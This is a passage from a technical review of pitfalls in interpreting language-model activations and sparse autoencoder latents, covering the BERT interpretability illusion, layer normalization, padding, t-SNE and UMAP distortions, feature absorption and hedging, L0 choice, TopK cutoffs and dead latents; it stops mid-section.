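Ranking can mislead about meaning as well as size. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the last of the 12 blocks in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that this block computes for a marker token at the start of the input. They treated each number as a neuron and listed the ten sentences with the highest values for it.

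They did this separately for four datasets: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other samples from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages from the question-answering dataset described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings had nothing in common.

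To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each list of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether a list held top examples or a random sample. Some lists came from random directions, which are random weighted combinations of the 768 numbers.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
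|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining them. But random directions produced readable patterns just as well as neurons did, so a readable pattern was no evidence that a neuron was a special unit. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

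Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest out in any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction leads to a different neighbourhood in each. To test this, they measured how much the similarities among top sentences overlapped with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are low, so neighbourhoods may not be the whole explanation.

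A few unusual sentences also appeared in many of the lists. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others held 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared 56 times. A reader comparing these lists could conclude that the neurons were redundant, but the repetition came from the sentences. Vector length did not cause the repetition, because most vectors had about the same length and rescaling them generally left the top sentences unchanged. The illusion also persisted without the most distant 10% of sentences.

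Some directions in BERT do have a stable relation to words, but a top-ten list is a poor way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed this trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. In all four datasets, 1.9% of pairs showed it, compared with almost none by chance.

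They advised testing every interpretation on several datasets. Bricken and colleagues similarly say that descriptions of SAE latents should make sense on diverse text, possibly including unusual examples written as a test. Later papers apply the phrase "interpretability illusion" to other methods. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) uses it for simplified versions of a network, and Makelov and colleagues (2023) use it for experiments that alter part of an activation. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that their technical definition would count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. This objection concerns interventions, so it does not affect the BERT result. However, the BERT result is based on only one model, one marker token and the last block, with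 an informal look at earlier layers.

### The weaker activations

SAE latents have a better record than BERT's neurons, although their top examples are still unrepresentative. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had one language model describe more than 500 latents from example texts and another use the descriptions to predict where the latents fire. They tested each description on 100 texts that activated the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out texts that did not activate the latent, but they missed many weaker activations, which a test on strong activations alone would not have shown. Examples from the whole range sometimes led to descriptions too broad to be useful.

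Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested latents without using written descriptions. Human judges saw four texts that activate a latent with similar strength and one that does not, and had to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Over 56 latents from TopK SAEs, the judges succeeded 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time with the strongest activations. They did worse with weaker activations but stayed well above chance. The judges were the researchers themselves, which makes the exact percentages less certain.

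A further test took all five texts from the same latent, but one from a different part of its activation range. If a latent only meant "present" or "absent", no one could pick out the odd text more often than by chance. A language model succeeded 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and the odd text came from the weakest. The meaning of many latents therefore shifts with activation strength, and their strongest examples show only one end of that range.

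The remedy is to sample examples across the range. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses 40 examples per latent, four from each tenth of the range, and reports accuracy for each tenth. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) combines the five strongest examples with five random ones, because the strongest are often near-copies that draw attention to their shared wording. The examples should also come from different documents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some latents that fire on long stretches of text get detailed descriptions when all the examples share a context and vague ones when they don't.

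Checking a description only against activating examples misses texts that fit the description but don't activate the latent. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the correlation between activation and description over all inputs. Having three people label every image for one neuron in a vision model would cost about $600. The paper reduces the number of labels about 30-fold by showing people mostly images likely to affect the correlation, then weighting each result to correct for the uneven sampling. Even a good score has limited meaning, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores don't separate trained models from random ones.

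### One scale for layers of different size

Plots that compare layers are also harder to interpret because activation vectors get longer with depth. For example, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, an informal post about GPT-2 Small, reports the results of running 70 texts through published L1 SAEs with 24,576 latents each. The strongest latent activation was about 13 at layer 6 and about 37 at layer 11, which the post takes as consistent with sharper, more specialised representations in later layers.

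Longer activation vectors could produce the same rise. An encoder is linear apart from its offsets and σ, so if the offsets are ignored, tripling an activation's length triples its pre-activations. The post reports no correction for length, and each layer has its own SAE, whose units may differ from those of the others. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) cautions more generally that the size of a latent's activation is not well understood, and its default method records only whether a latent fires.

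Norm-matched noise can separate length from specialisation. A researcher replaces each activation with a random vector of the same length, then repeats the whole plot. In d dimensions, a random vector of length L has a component along any fixed direction with a standard deviation of

L / √d

If the encoder directions have length one and there are no offsets, random vectors of length 20 in 4,096 dimensions produce responses with a standard deviation of 0.31. The largest of 1.6 billion responses is then about 1.9. For random vectors of length 60, it is about 5.7. The peak triples between two such layers because the vectors are three times as long, so a rise in the peak needs another explanation only if it is larger than the rise expected from noise.

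A simpler control is to divide each layer's values by the median length of its activations, which is the safest measure of their typical length. In the earlier example of one token of length 3,000 among 1,000 of length 20, the median is 20 but the root mean square is 97. Dividing by the root mean square would make ordinary tokens look almost five times too weak in any layer where one token is that long. In a model that cancels its massive values in the last block or two, ordinary tokens would then appear to become almost five times stronger just before the output.

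Many plots clip their values, drawing everything beyond some limit in the same colour, which has a similar effect. With limits of ±3, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 is clipped at 0.3% of points, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 is clipped at 32%. The layer with the larger values looks saturated because its clipped points merge into a uniform block. Fixed thresholds cause the same problem. In the GPT-2 post, a latent counted as responding to a text if its activation was above 5, which is 38% of the peak at layer 6 but only 14% at layer 11. Scaling each layer before applying the limit makes the comparison fairer, as long as the caption gives the share of clipped points.

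### Padding, averages and the first token

Masking changed the findings of the GPT-2 post. The author divided the 70 texts into seven categories, such as Python code and URLs, and looked for a "specialist" latent in each. A latent's score was the number of texts in the category that activated it, minus the number of texts outside the category that did. A category had a specialist if any of its five strongest latents scored above zero.

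At first the author found almost no specialists at any layer, because the averages included padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. If a latent averages 6 on five real tokens and 0 on 15 padding tokens, its average for the text is 1.5, well below the threshold of 5. After the author removed the padding, five of the seven categories had a specialist at layer 6 and all seven had one by layer 10, which looked like increasing specialisation with depth.

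The trend came from a second mistake, which was averaging each text's raw activations before passing them through the SAE. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 8 on one token and −2 on nine others. The average is −1, which the SAE sets to zero. Encoding each token first gives one response of 8 and nine zeros, for an average of 0.8. With both mistakes corrected, all seven categories had a specialist at each of the four layers tested.

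The case is better evidence about masking than about GPT-2. The corrected count doesn't prove that depth makes no difference, because seven is the maximum, a score of 1 is enough to qualify, and most categories still had higher scores in deeper layers. The scores also come from the same 70 texts used to choose the latents.

Padding dilutes responses, but the first token can overwhelm them. Suppose again that we have norm-matched noise, with 100,000 token vectors of length 20 and one of length 3,000. The long token's response to a random latent has a standard deviation of 47, whereas the strongest response among the other tokens is about 1.3. The long token would therefore come first in the top-token lists of nearly half the latents, making the dictionary look highly redundant. If the model cancels that token's massive values near its output, the apparent redundancy could disappear there too.

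The control is to show each plot with and without special tokens. Leaving out only the first token may not be enough, since full stops and line breaks also have massive values in some models. The SAE's training data matters too. Paulo and colleagues discarded start-of-text activations for Google's Gemma models after learning that the SAEs had not been trained on them.

The choice of text can even make latents look dead. In a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on 10 million tokens of web text split into 256-token pieces. With 1,024-token pieces, the length used in training, the share was 5%. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, it was 1% even with 256-token pieces.

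### Clusters on a flat page

Researchers often look for clusters by compressing activations into two dimensions, usually with t-SNE or UMAP, two methods that try to keep neighbouring points together. t-SNE turns the distance d between points i and j into the probability that i would pick j as a neighbour:

P(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here σ_i is a distance scale that t-SNE sets for each point, and the sum runs over all the other points. The method then arranges the points on the page so that their neighbour probabilities match these as closely as possible.

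Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that this formula is unaffected by adding a constant C to every squared distance. The addition multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. If points lie at distance 1 from others in their cluster and at distance 2 from points in another cluster, adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.20. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters on a scale from −1 to 1, falls from 0.5 to about 0.015. The clusters have almost vanished, but the possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same.

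This insensitivity can also help t-SNE reveal real groups that noise would otherwise hide, because unrelated noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. But the plot can't show whether the groups account for most of the variation or hardly any of it.

The opposite distortion affects extreme values. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot place one point very far from all the others, however extreme it was in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other records, while a plot of the first principal components separated most of the frauds from the rest. A token with massive activations could therefore look like an outlier in a principal component plot and an ordinary cluster member in a t-SNE plot.

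UMAP has similar weaknesses, and rerunning it is not a reliable way to detect them. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran it 1,000 times on points from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, which has no clusters. The plots consistently showed the same false areas of high and low density. On another dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. They recommend adding a little noise or leaving out some points before each run. They found that 1% to 5% noise reduced the false structure without much harm to the plots' overall quality.

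Clustering should be measured on the original activations, not on a two-dimensional plot of them. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) points out that a silhouette score calculated on the projection cannot show whether a cluster is an artefact. Bolukbasi and colleagues' UMAP plot showed their four datasets as separate clusters. They checked this with a linear classifier on the full 768 dimensions, and it could also separate most of the datasets.

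## What does the sparsity rule add?

A sparsity rule changes latent activations before anyone ranks or plots them, and each rule leaves its own mark. Take a latent whose decoder direction has length one and is at right angles to all the others. Suppose that on some token the value that would reconstruct the activation best is a. An L1 SAE instead favours the value z that minimises

(a − z)² + λz

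The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2, so every active value is too small by λ/2. A JumpReLU SAE, whose penalty is the same for every active latent regardless of its size, ideally keeps a unchanged if a² is greater than λ and sets it to zero otherwise. The table applies both rules, with λ = 1, to a token with four latents, and adds a TopK SAE with k = 3.

| Best value | L1 | JumpReLU | TopK |
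|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shrinkage makes the strongest latent look more extreme than it is. In the L1 SAE, the first value is 15 times the third, when it should be about 6 times. The JumpReLU SAE gets the strong values right but produces no values between zero and its threshold, so a histogram could show two separate groups of tokens.

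The size of these effects depends on the length of the activations, which increases with depth. In a layer with activations three times as long, the four best values would be 15, 6, 2.4 and 1.2. With λ still at 1, the L1 SAE would keep all four, and the ratio of the first to the third would fall below 8. A researcher who used the same λ in every layer could mistake the extra active latent for a richer representation in the later layer. Rescaling each layer's activations to the same typical length before training prevents this.

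### Fixed and shared budgets

In a TopK SAE with k = 64, a token that is a sum of five features needs only five latents, and the other 59 places go to the latents with the next highest scores. Many TopK SAEs also set negative scores to zero, so some of these extra latents stay inactive. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that the k-th highest score is often negative when k is large. The remaining extra latents are active even though the token doesn't need them, and a display that lists all active latents presents them in the same way as the first five.

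A token made of 100 equally strong features has the opposite problem. The SAE drops 36 of them, which removes 36% of the squared length if the features are at right angles. Raising k to 100 would solve this but add even more filler to the simple token.

BatchTopK handles this pair better. It allows 128 latents across the two tokens, which need 105, so only 23 places are left over. But the tokens now share one budget, which favours longer activations because their latents have larger values. Suppose two tokens each have 100 candidate latents with exponentially distributed strengths, and one token's activation is three times as long as the other's. With an average budget of 32 latents per token, the long token would get about 51 and the short one about 13. The fixed threshold used after training also favours longer activations.

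Bussmann and colleagues found that the beginning-of-text token was among those with the fewest active latents, although its activation is extremely long in many models. By the reasoning above, tokens with the longest activations should have the most active latents. A likely reason for the exception is that this token's activation barely changes from text to text, so one or two latents can reconstruct it. Length may still matter among ordinary tokens, where the content varies. A researcher could test this by plotting the number of active latents against activation length, then retraining the SAE on activations rescaled to length one to see whether the relation disappears.

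### A general latent with holes

If a word is "short", it also starts with S. When one property implies another like this, an SAE can activate one fewer latent by merging them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The general latent, or parent, stops firing on "short", and the specific latent, or child, adds both directions to the reconstruction.

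They prove that the L1 penalty rewards the merger. Let f₁ be the parent feature and f₂ the child, both of length one and at right angles, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

encoder 1 = f₁ − δf₂, decoder 1 = f₁

encoder 2 = f₂, decoder 2 = f₂ + δf₁

When both features are present, the first latent is 1 − δ and the second is 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ for any δ, so absorption doesn't make it less accurate. But the summed activation is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as absorption becomes complete, and L0 drops from 2 to 1 when δ reaches 1.

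The proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer than one, but in many SAEs it can't. If its length stays at one, the second latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) instead, and the sum falls from 2 to 1.41, so the incentive to merge is weaker but still there. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but merging frees one of its k active latents, which can then lower the error elsewhere.

Trained SAEs behave as the proof predicts. Chanin and colleagues generated data from four known features, and an L1 SAE with four latents recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, its parent, the SAE merged the pair but still recovered the other two. Absorption became partial when the strength of the parent feature varied. The parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and it did not fire when the parent feature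 dropped to 0.75. A latent can therefore fire weakly on a strong feature because another latent already represents most of it.

Researchers looked for absorption in a real model by giving Google's Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the residual stream and compared it with the best-matching latent for each letter in published JumpReLU SAEs. No SAE did as well as the probe. In an SAE for layer 3, one latent seemed to respond to words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a latent's responses that are correct with the share of cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1. The latent did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word.

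A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction overlapped with the probe's about a fifth as much as the S latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent. Once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from it, switching it off had no significant effect.

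A case counted as absorption when the probe got the letter right, the usual latents for that letter did not fire, and a single other latent that overlapped with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. The rate rose with wider dictionaries and lower L0. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for smaller models. The count is probably too low, because it misses words where absorption is spread across several latents or where the usual latent fires weakly.

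Absorption showed no obvious trend across layers, but the test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma's 26, numbered from 0. Beyond that layer, attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so changing the activation at the original word has little effect. The layers the test can't cover are almost exactly this model's late layers, so it is not known whether absorption is more or less common there.

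Absorption is hard to notice in a top-k display. The strongest tokens for the S latent all start with S, and the list doesn't show that the latent fails to fire on "short". The strongest latents for "short" include a large, very specific one and no general one, which could suggest that the model has stopped representing first letters. The hierarchy between the two properties is real, but the SAE causes the general latent's failure to fire on "short".

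### Splitting, and dictionaries that are too narrow

Feature splitting is a milder change, in which several latents divide a property between them. In a layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They let a classifier use one latent, then two, and so on, and counted a split if an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits were more common at lower L0, and wider dictionaries often have more specific latents. A cluster of similar latents in a plot may therefore represent parts of a single property, and the number of parts depends partly on the dictionary.

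*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents also mixes correlated features together. In one example, the SAE has a single latent for two features. The first feature occurs alone on 30% of tokens, both occur together on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second whenever it appears, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. A latent tilted about 17 degrees towards the second feature matches neither, but it lowers the error to 0.07 because it captures part of the second feature and reconstructs the first only slightly worse.

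When two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging when features were merely positively correlated, but not when one implied the other or when they were negatively correlated. Even when features were independent, the decoder's constant offset included the missing feature at its average value of 0.2, adding that amount to every token.

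In real models nobody knows the correct features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. If the old latents contained parts of the new ones, the extra training should remove those parts. They measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, and compared this with the shift along 64 random directions and with the shift in an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents.

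For SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging decreased sharply with width but never reached zero. Low L0 slightly increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, which also showed more hedging than L1 SAEs. Hedging did not vary much with depth, so it is a poor explanation for a pattern that appears only in late layers. The largest dictionary in these tests was small by current standards, and the models had only one to two billion parameters.

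A narrower dictionary has less absorption but more hedging. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. But those latents amount to a very narrow SAE, so Matryoshka SAEs also have more hedging. Giving the narrow levels less weight in training improved several test scores but did not eliminate absorption or hedging.

### Can L0 itself be wrong?

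Papers usually present L0 as a trade-off: fewer active latents are easier to read but reconstruct less. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE trained at any other value learns wrong latents. The reasoning is similar to that for hedging. If a token has more features than the SAE is allowed active latents, a latent can reduce the error by including part of another feature that often occurs with its own.

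The main test used artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50. With an L0 of 18 it learned many correct latents and some mixtures, and with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had 4.88, so selecting SAEs by reconstruction at that fixed L0 would have rejected the correct dictionary.

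Even a slightly wrong limit can do damage. In a smaller example with two features present on average, an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it when trained with L0 set to 1.8. The damage can also persist after the limit is corrected. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to the correct 11 kept many wrong latents, whereas one whose L0 came down from 20 recovered.

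For language models, where the true features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions overlap and the average rises. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct L0. In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Classifiers built from a few latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, also did best at around that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

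The evidence for mixing at low L0 is strong in artificial data, but 200 is not a general target. In one Gemma layer the measure stayed low over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They tested layers 5, 7 and 12, none of them late. In the first-letter experiments, the cleanest latents appeared at a much lower L0, 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Those experiments used other SAEs and tested whether one latent could recognise one letter, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the best L0 depends on the task.

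A single L0 may not suit all the latents of one SAE. At an L0 of 750, most latents in a Gemma SAE overlapped less with typical activations than at 200, while a separate group overlapped much more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect the L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

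### Latents close to the cutoff

If low L0 causes mixing, raising it should help, but Huang and colleagues found a drawback to doing so in TopK SAEs. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and reviewed the results by hand. They then measured each latent's sensitivity, which is how often a latent active on the original text was still active on the paraphrase. Their SAEs, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, combined three dictionary widths with three values of k, with three training runs each. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

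| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

Sensitivity fell as k rose and barely changed with width, while the reconstruction error at the largest width improved from 1.35 to 0.89. Researchers tend to increase k and width together, so the two effects are hard to separate in ordinary use. Part of the drop in sensitivity could in principle come from the definition of "rare", since a higher k makes the average latent fire more often and changes which latents count as rare. But a narrower dictionary also raises the average firing rate, and it had almost no effect on sensitivity.

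Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to closely spaced scores around the cutoff. The scores ranked k and k + 1 differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of texts with k = 32 and on 54% with k = 128. When scores are that close, a slight change in wording can swap the last latent that fires with the first that doesn't. Of the active latents nearest the cutoff, 94% stopped firing on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

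The pattern also holds in late layers, though less strongly. When we compare a GPT-2 latent that dropped out with one that stayed, the one that dropped out is closer to the cutoff 85% of the time at layer 4 and 75% of the time at layer 11 (chance is 50%). Latents at the bottom of a TopK list are therefore the least reliable at every depth tested.

Crowding is only part of the explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two scores at the cutoff were nearly equal on 74% of texts, yet rare latents stayed active after paraphrasing 93% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained SAEs to widen the gap between these scores, crowding halved, but sensitivity fell further and the error quadrupled. Training active latents to stay ranked above their close competitors worked better. It raised sensitivity on new texts from 47% to 56% in GPT-2 but made no real difference in Gemma-2-9B.

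The percentages also depend on how the test represents a text. It averages the activations of up to 64 tokens and encodes the average, although the SAE was trained on single tokens. The GPT-2 post about specialist latents showed that averaging before encoding can change which latents fire. Some latents may also respond to exact wording, and those should stop firing on a paraphrase. The comparison between settings is therefore more informative than the absolute sensitivity.

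### Sweeping the settings

To control for all these effects, researchers first reduce the pattern to a number, such as the ratio of the strongest latent to the median active one, or the size of a cluster. They then retrain the SAE with several values of L0, several widths and more than one sparsity rule, and check whether the number changes with these settings. The table lists how each fault should respond.

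| Fault | Lower L0 | Wider dictionary | Different rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Grows with the L1 penalty | No direct effect | Absent without a penalty on size |
| TopK filler | Decreases | No direct effect | Decreases with BatchTopK |
| Splitting | Increases | Increases | Persists |
| Absorption | Increases | Increases | Persists |
| Hedging | Increases slightly | Decreases | Weaker with L1 than BatchTopK |
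| Mixing from too low an L0 | Increases | Not a substitute for a higher L0 | Occurs with BatchTopK and JumpReLU |
| Dropouts at the TopK cutoff | Decrease | Little change | Specific to a fixed k |

The researcher should vary width and L0 independently, because their effects can cancel out. Five values of L0 and three widths make 15 SAEs for each layer and rule. Each must be trained from scratch, since an SAE that began with too low an L0 may never recover. When comparing rules, the researcher should match the L0 that the SAEs reach, not their penalty settings. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on artificial data, a wide range of JumpReLU penalties led to nearly the same L0. A sweep over the penalty could therefore have made a result look stable when the sparsity had hardly changed.

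If the pattern changes with an SAE setting, its size reflects the SAE more than the model. The pattern may still correspond to something real in the model. For example, the split between "l" and "L" depends on the dictionary, but tokens do differ in case, and the model may well represent that difference.

A pattern that stays the same across the sweep can't be due to one particular budget, width or rule, but it can still be due to something all the SAEs share. They all assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and they all score better for using fewer of them. Absorption is the clearest example of this risk, because it appeared at every width and L0 tested and under L1, TopK and JumpReLU rules, so the sweep alone would make it look like a property of the model.

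A linear probe can reveal where a latent fails to activate, because it reads the same model activations without a sparsity rule. If the probe correctly detects a property in tokens where the latent for that property does not activate, that is a reason to doubt the latent before doubting the model. A probe needs labelled examples, however, so it can only test for properties that somebody has already thought of.

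## Why do some latents never fire and others fire almost always?

In some SAEs, most latents are dead before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares TopK SAEs trained with the same settings on many kinds of model. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The paper traces the difference to activations whose mean is far from zero. Such a mean can also make latents fire on every token, so some dead latents and some dense ones have the same cause.

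### A constant shift and a varying signal

Suppose an SAE's offsets are zero when training starts and its encoder directions are random. Let μ be the mean activation and w the encoder direction of one latent, with length one. The latent's pre-activation on an activation x is then a sum of two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The shift, w · μ, is the same for every token, and only the signal, w · (x − μ), depends on the text. Simon and colleagues give the example of a dimension that is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If the latent's weight on that dimension is 0.01, the shift is +10 and the latent is positive on every token. If the weight is −0.01, the shift is −10, and a signal with a standard deviation of about 1 will never make the latent positive.

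They measure the severity of the offset as

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the list of standard deviations of the separate dimensions and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The share of dead latents at the start follows from γ. As with norm-matched noise, a random direction in d dimensions picks up about 1/√d of a vector's length. Across latents, the shift therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d, while the signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. A latent with a negative shift stays alive if its signal outweighs the shift on at least one token. Over N tokens, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C is the value that a normal draw exceeds with probability 1/N. For 100,000 tokens, C is 4.26.

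A latent is "dead by ReLU" if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d, because its pre-activation then never rises above zero. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shift gives

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. The √d cancels, so the formula is the same for models of any width.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the k largest of n on at least one token. When γ is high, the shifts differ so much between latents that nearly the same k latents win every time. To have a chance, a latent must reach the level that only a fraction k/n of the shifts exceed. This level is t_k standard deviations above zero, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), and it replaces zero in the argument above:

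P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 5, C/γ is 0.85, so Φ(−0.85) = 20% of latents are dead under ReLU and Φ(1.57) = 94% are dead under TopK. The 94% includes the 20%, because a latent that is never positive can't exceed a positive threshold.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

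The shifts are symmetric around zero, so as many latents are always positive as are never positive. At γ = 15, each group makes up 39% of the latents, and the sign of the remaining 22% depends on the token. TopK then keeps only 64 latents per token, mostly the same ones each time.

### Does γ predict dead latents in real models?

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of latents that were dead before training in 454 combinations of model and layer, using 19 models of text, images, proteins or DNA. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, was 0.82 for latents dead by ReLU and 0.89 for latents dead by TopK. On artificial data, the death rate followed γ whether they changed the mean or the spread, so it depends on the ratio of the two rather than on either alone.

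The formula is less accurate when activations have occasional extreme values. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so some latents fired even though the formula predicted they never would.

The dimensions that raise γ are large on nearly every token and vary little. Massive activations have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, a dimension has the value 2,600 on one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest, so its mean is 2.6 but its standard deviation is 82. A few extreme tokens therefore lower γ and can hide a real offset in other dimensions. To prevent this, Simon and colleagues rescale every token's activation to the same length before they calculate γ. Rescaling does not change which latents have the largest pre-activations on a token, because it multiplies them all by the same number.

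Only five of the 19 models are language models, and they supply 87 of the 454 combinations. The largest Pythia or GPT-2 model among them has 410 million parameters. Some late layers of the language models start with many dead latents, with 33% dead at layer 11 of GPT-2 and 51% at layer 25 of ModernBERT-Large, a 28-layer text encoder. Subtracting a typical activation reduced both figures to zero.

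Simon and colleagues report that, even without this correction, they could train SAEs with no dead latents on all the language models in their suite. On many protein and vision models, even the best settings left most latents dead. They trained on only one middle layer per model, so the results may not hold in late layers. Still, the results make a large offset a poor default explanation when most of a language-model SAE's latents are still dead after training.

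### How dead latents revive

Training changes a weight according to its effect on the loss. A latent that never fires has no effect, so it can revive only if something else in the SAE changes first. Simon and colleagues tracked this process on artificial data with γ = 20. Latents that were positive but never made the top k revived within about 200,000 training steps, because the latents in the top k shrank and made room for them. Latents that were always negative revived only as the SAE's offset b moved towards μ and cancelled the shift, and they stayed dead when the researchers froze b.

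The offset b learns slowly, especially at high γ. At γ = 5 or less, b reached 99% of μ within about 200,000 steps. At γ = 20 it reached about 90% after 2 million steps, and at γ = 30 or more it reached only 50–70%, with 75–90% of latents still dead. Part of the delay arises because the live latents learn to reconstruct μ before b does, which removes most of the error that would otherwise push b toward μ. With all other weights frozen at γ = 20, b reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps.

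The recovery of dead latents also depends on the length of the mean activation, μ. One layer of AlphaFold3 and one of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, but μ had a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in the AlphaFold3 layer, compared with 83% in the ESM3 layer.

Researchers have several ways to help dead latents directly:

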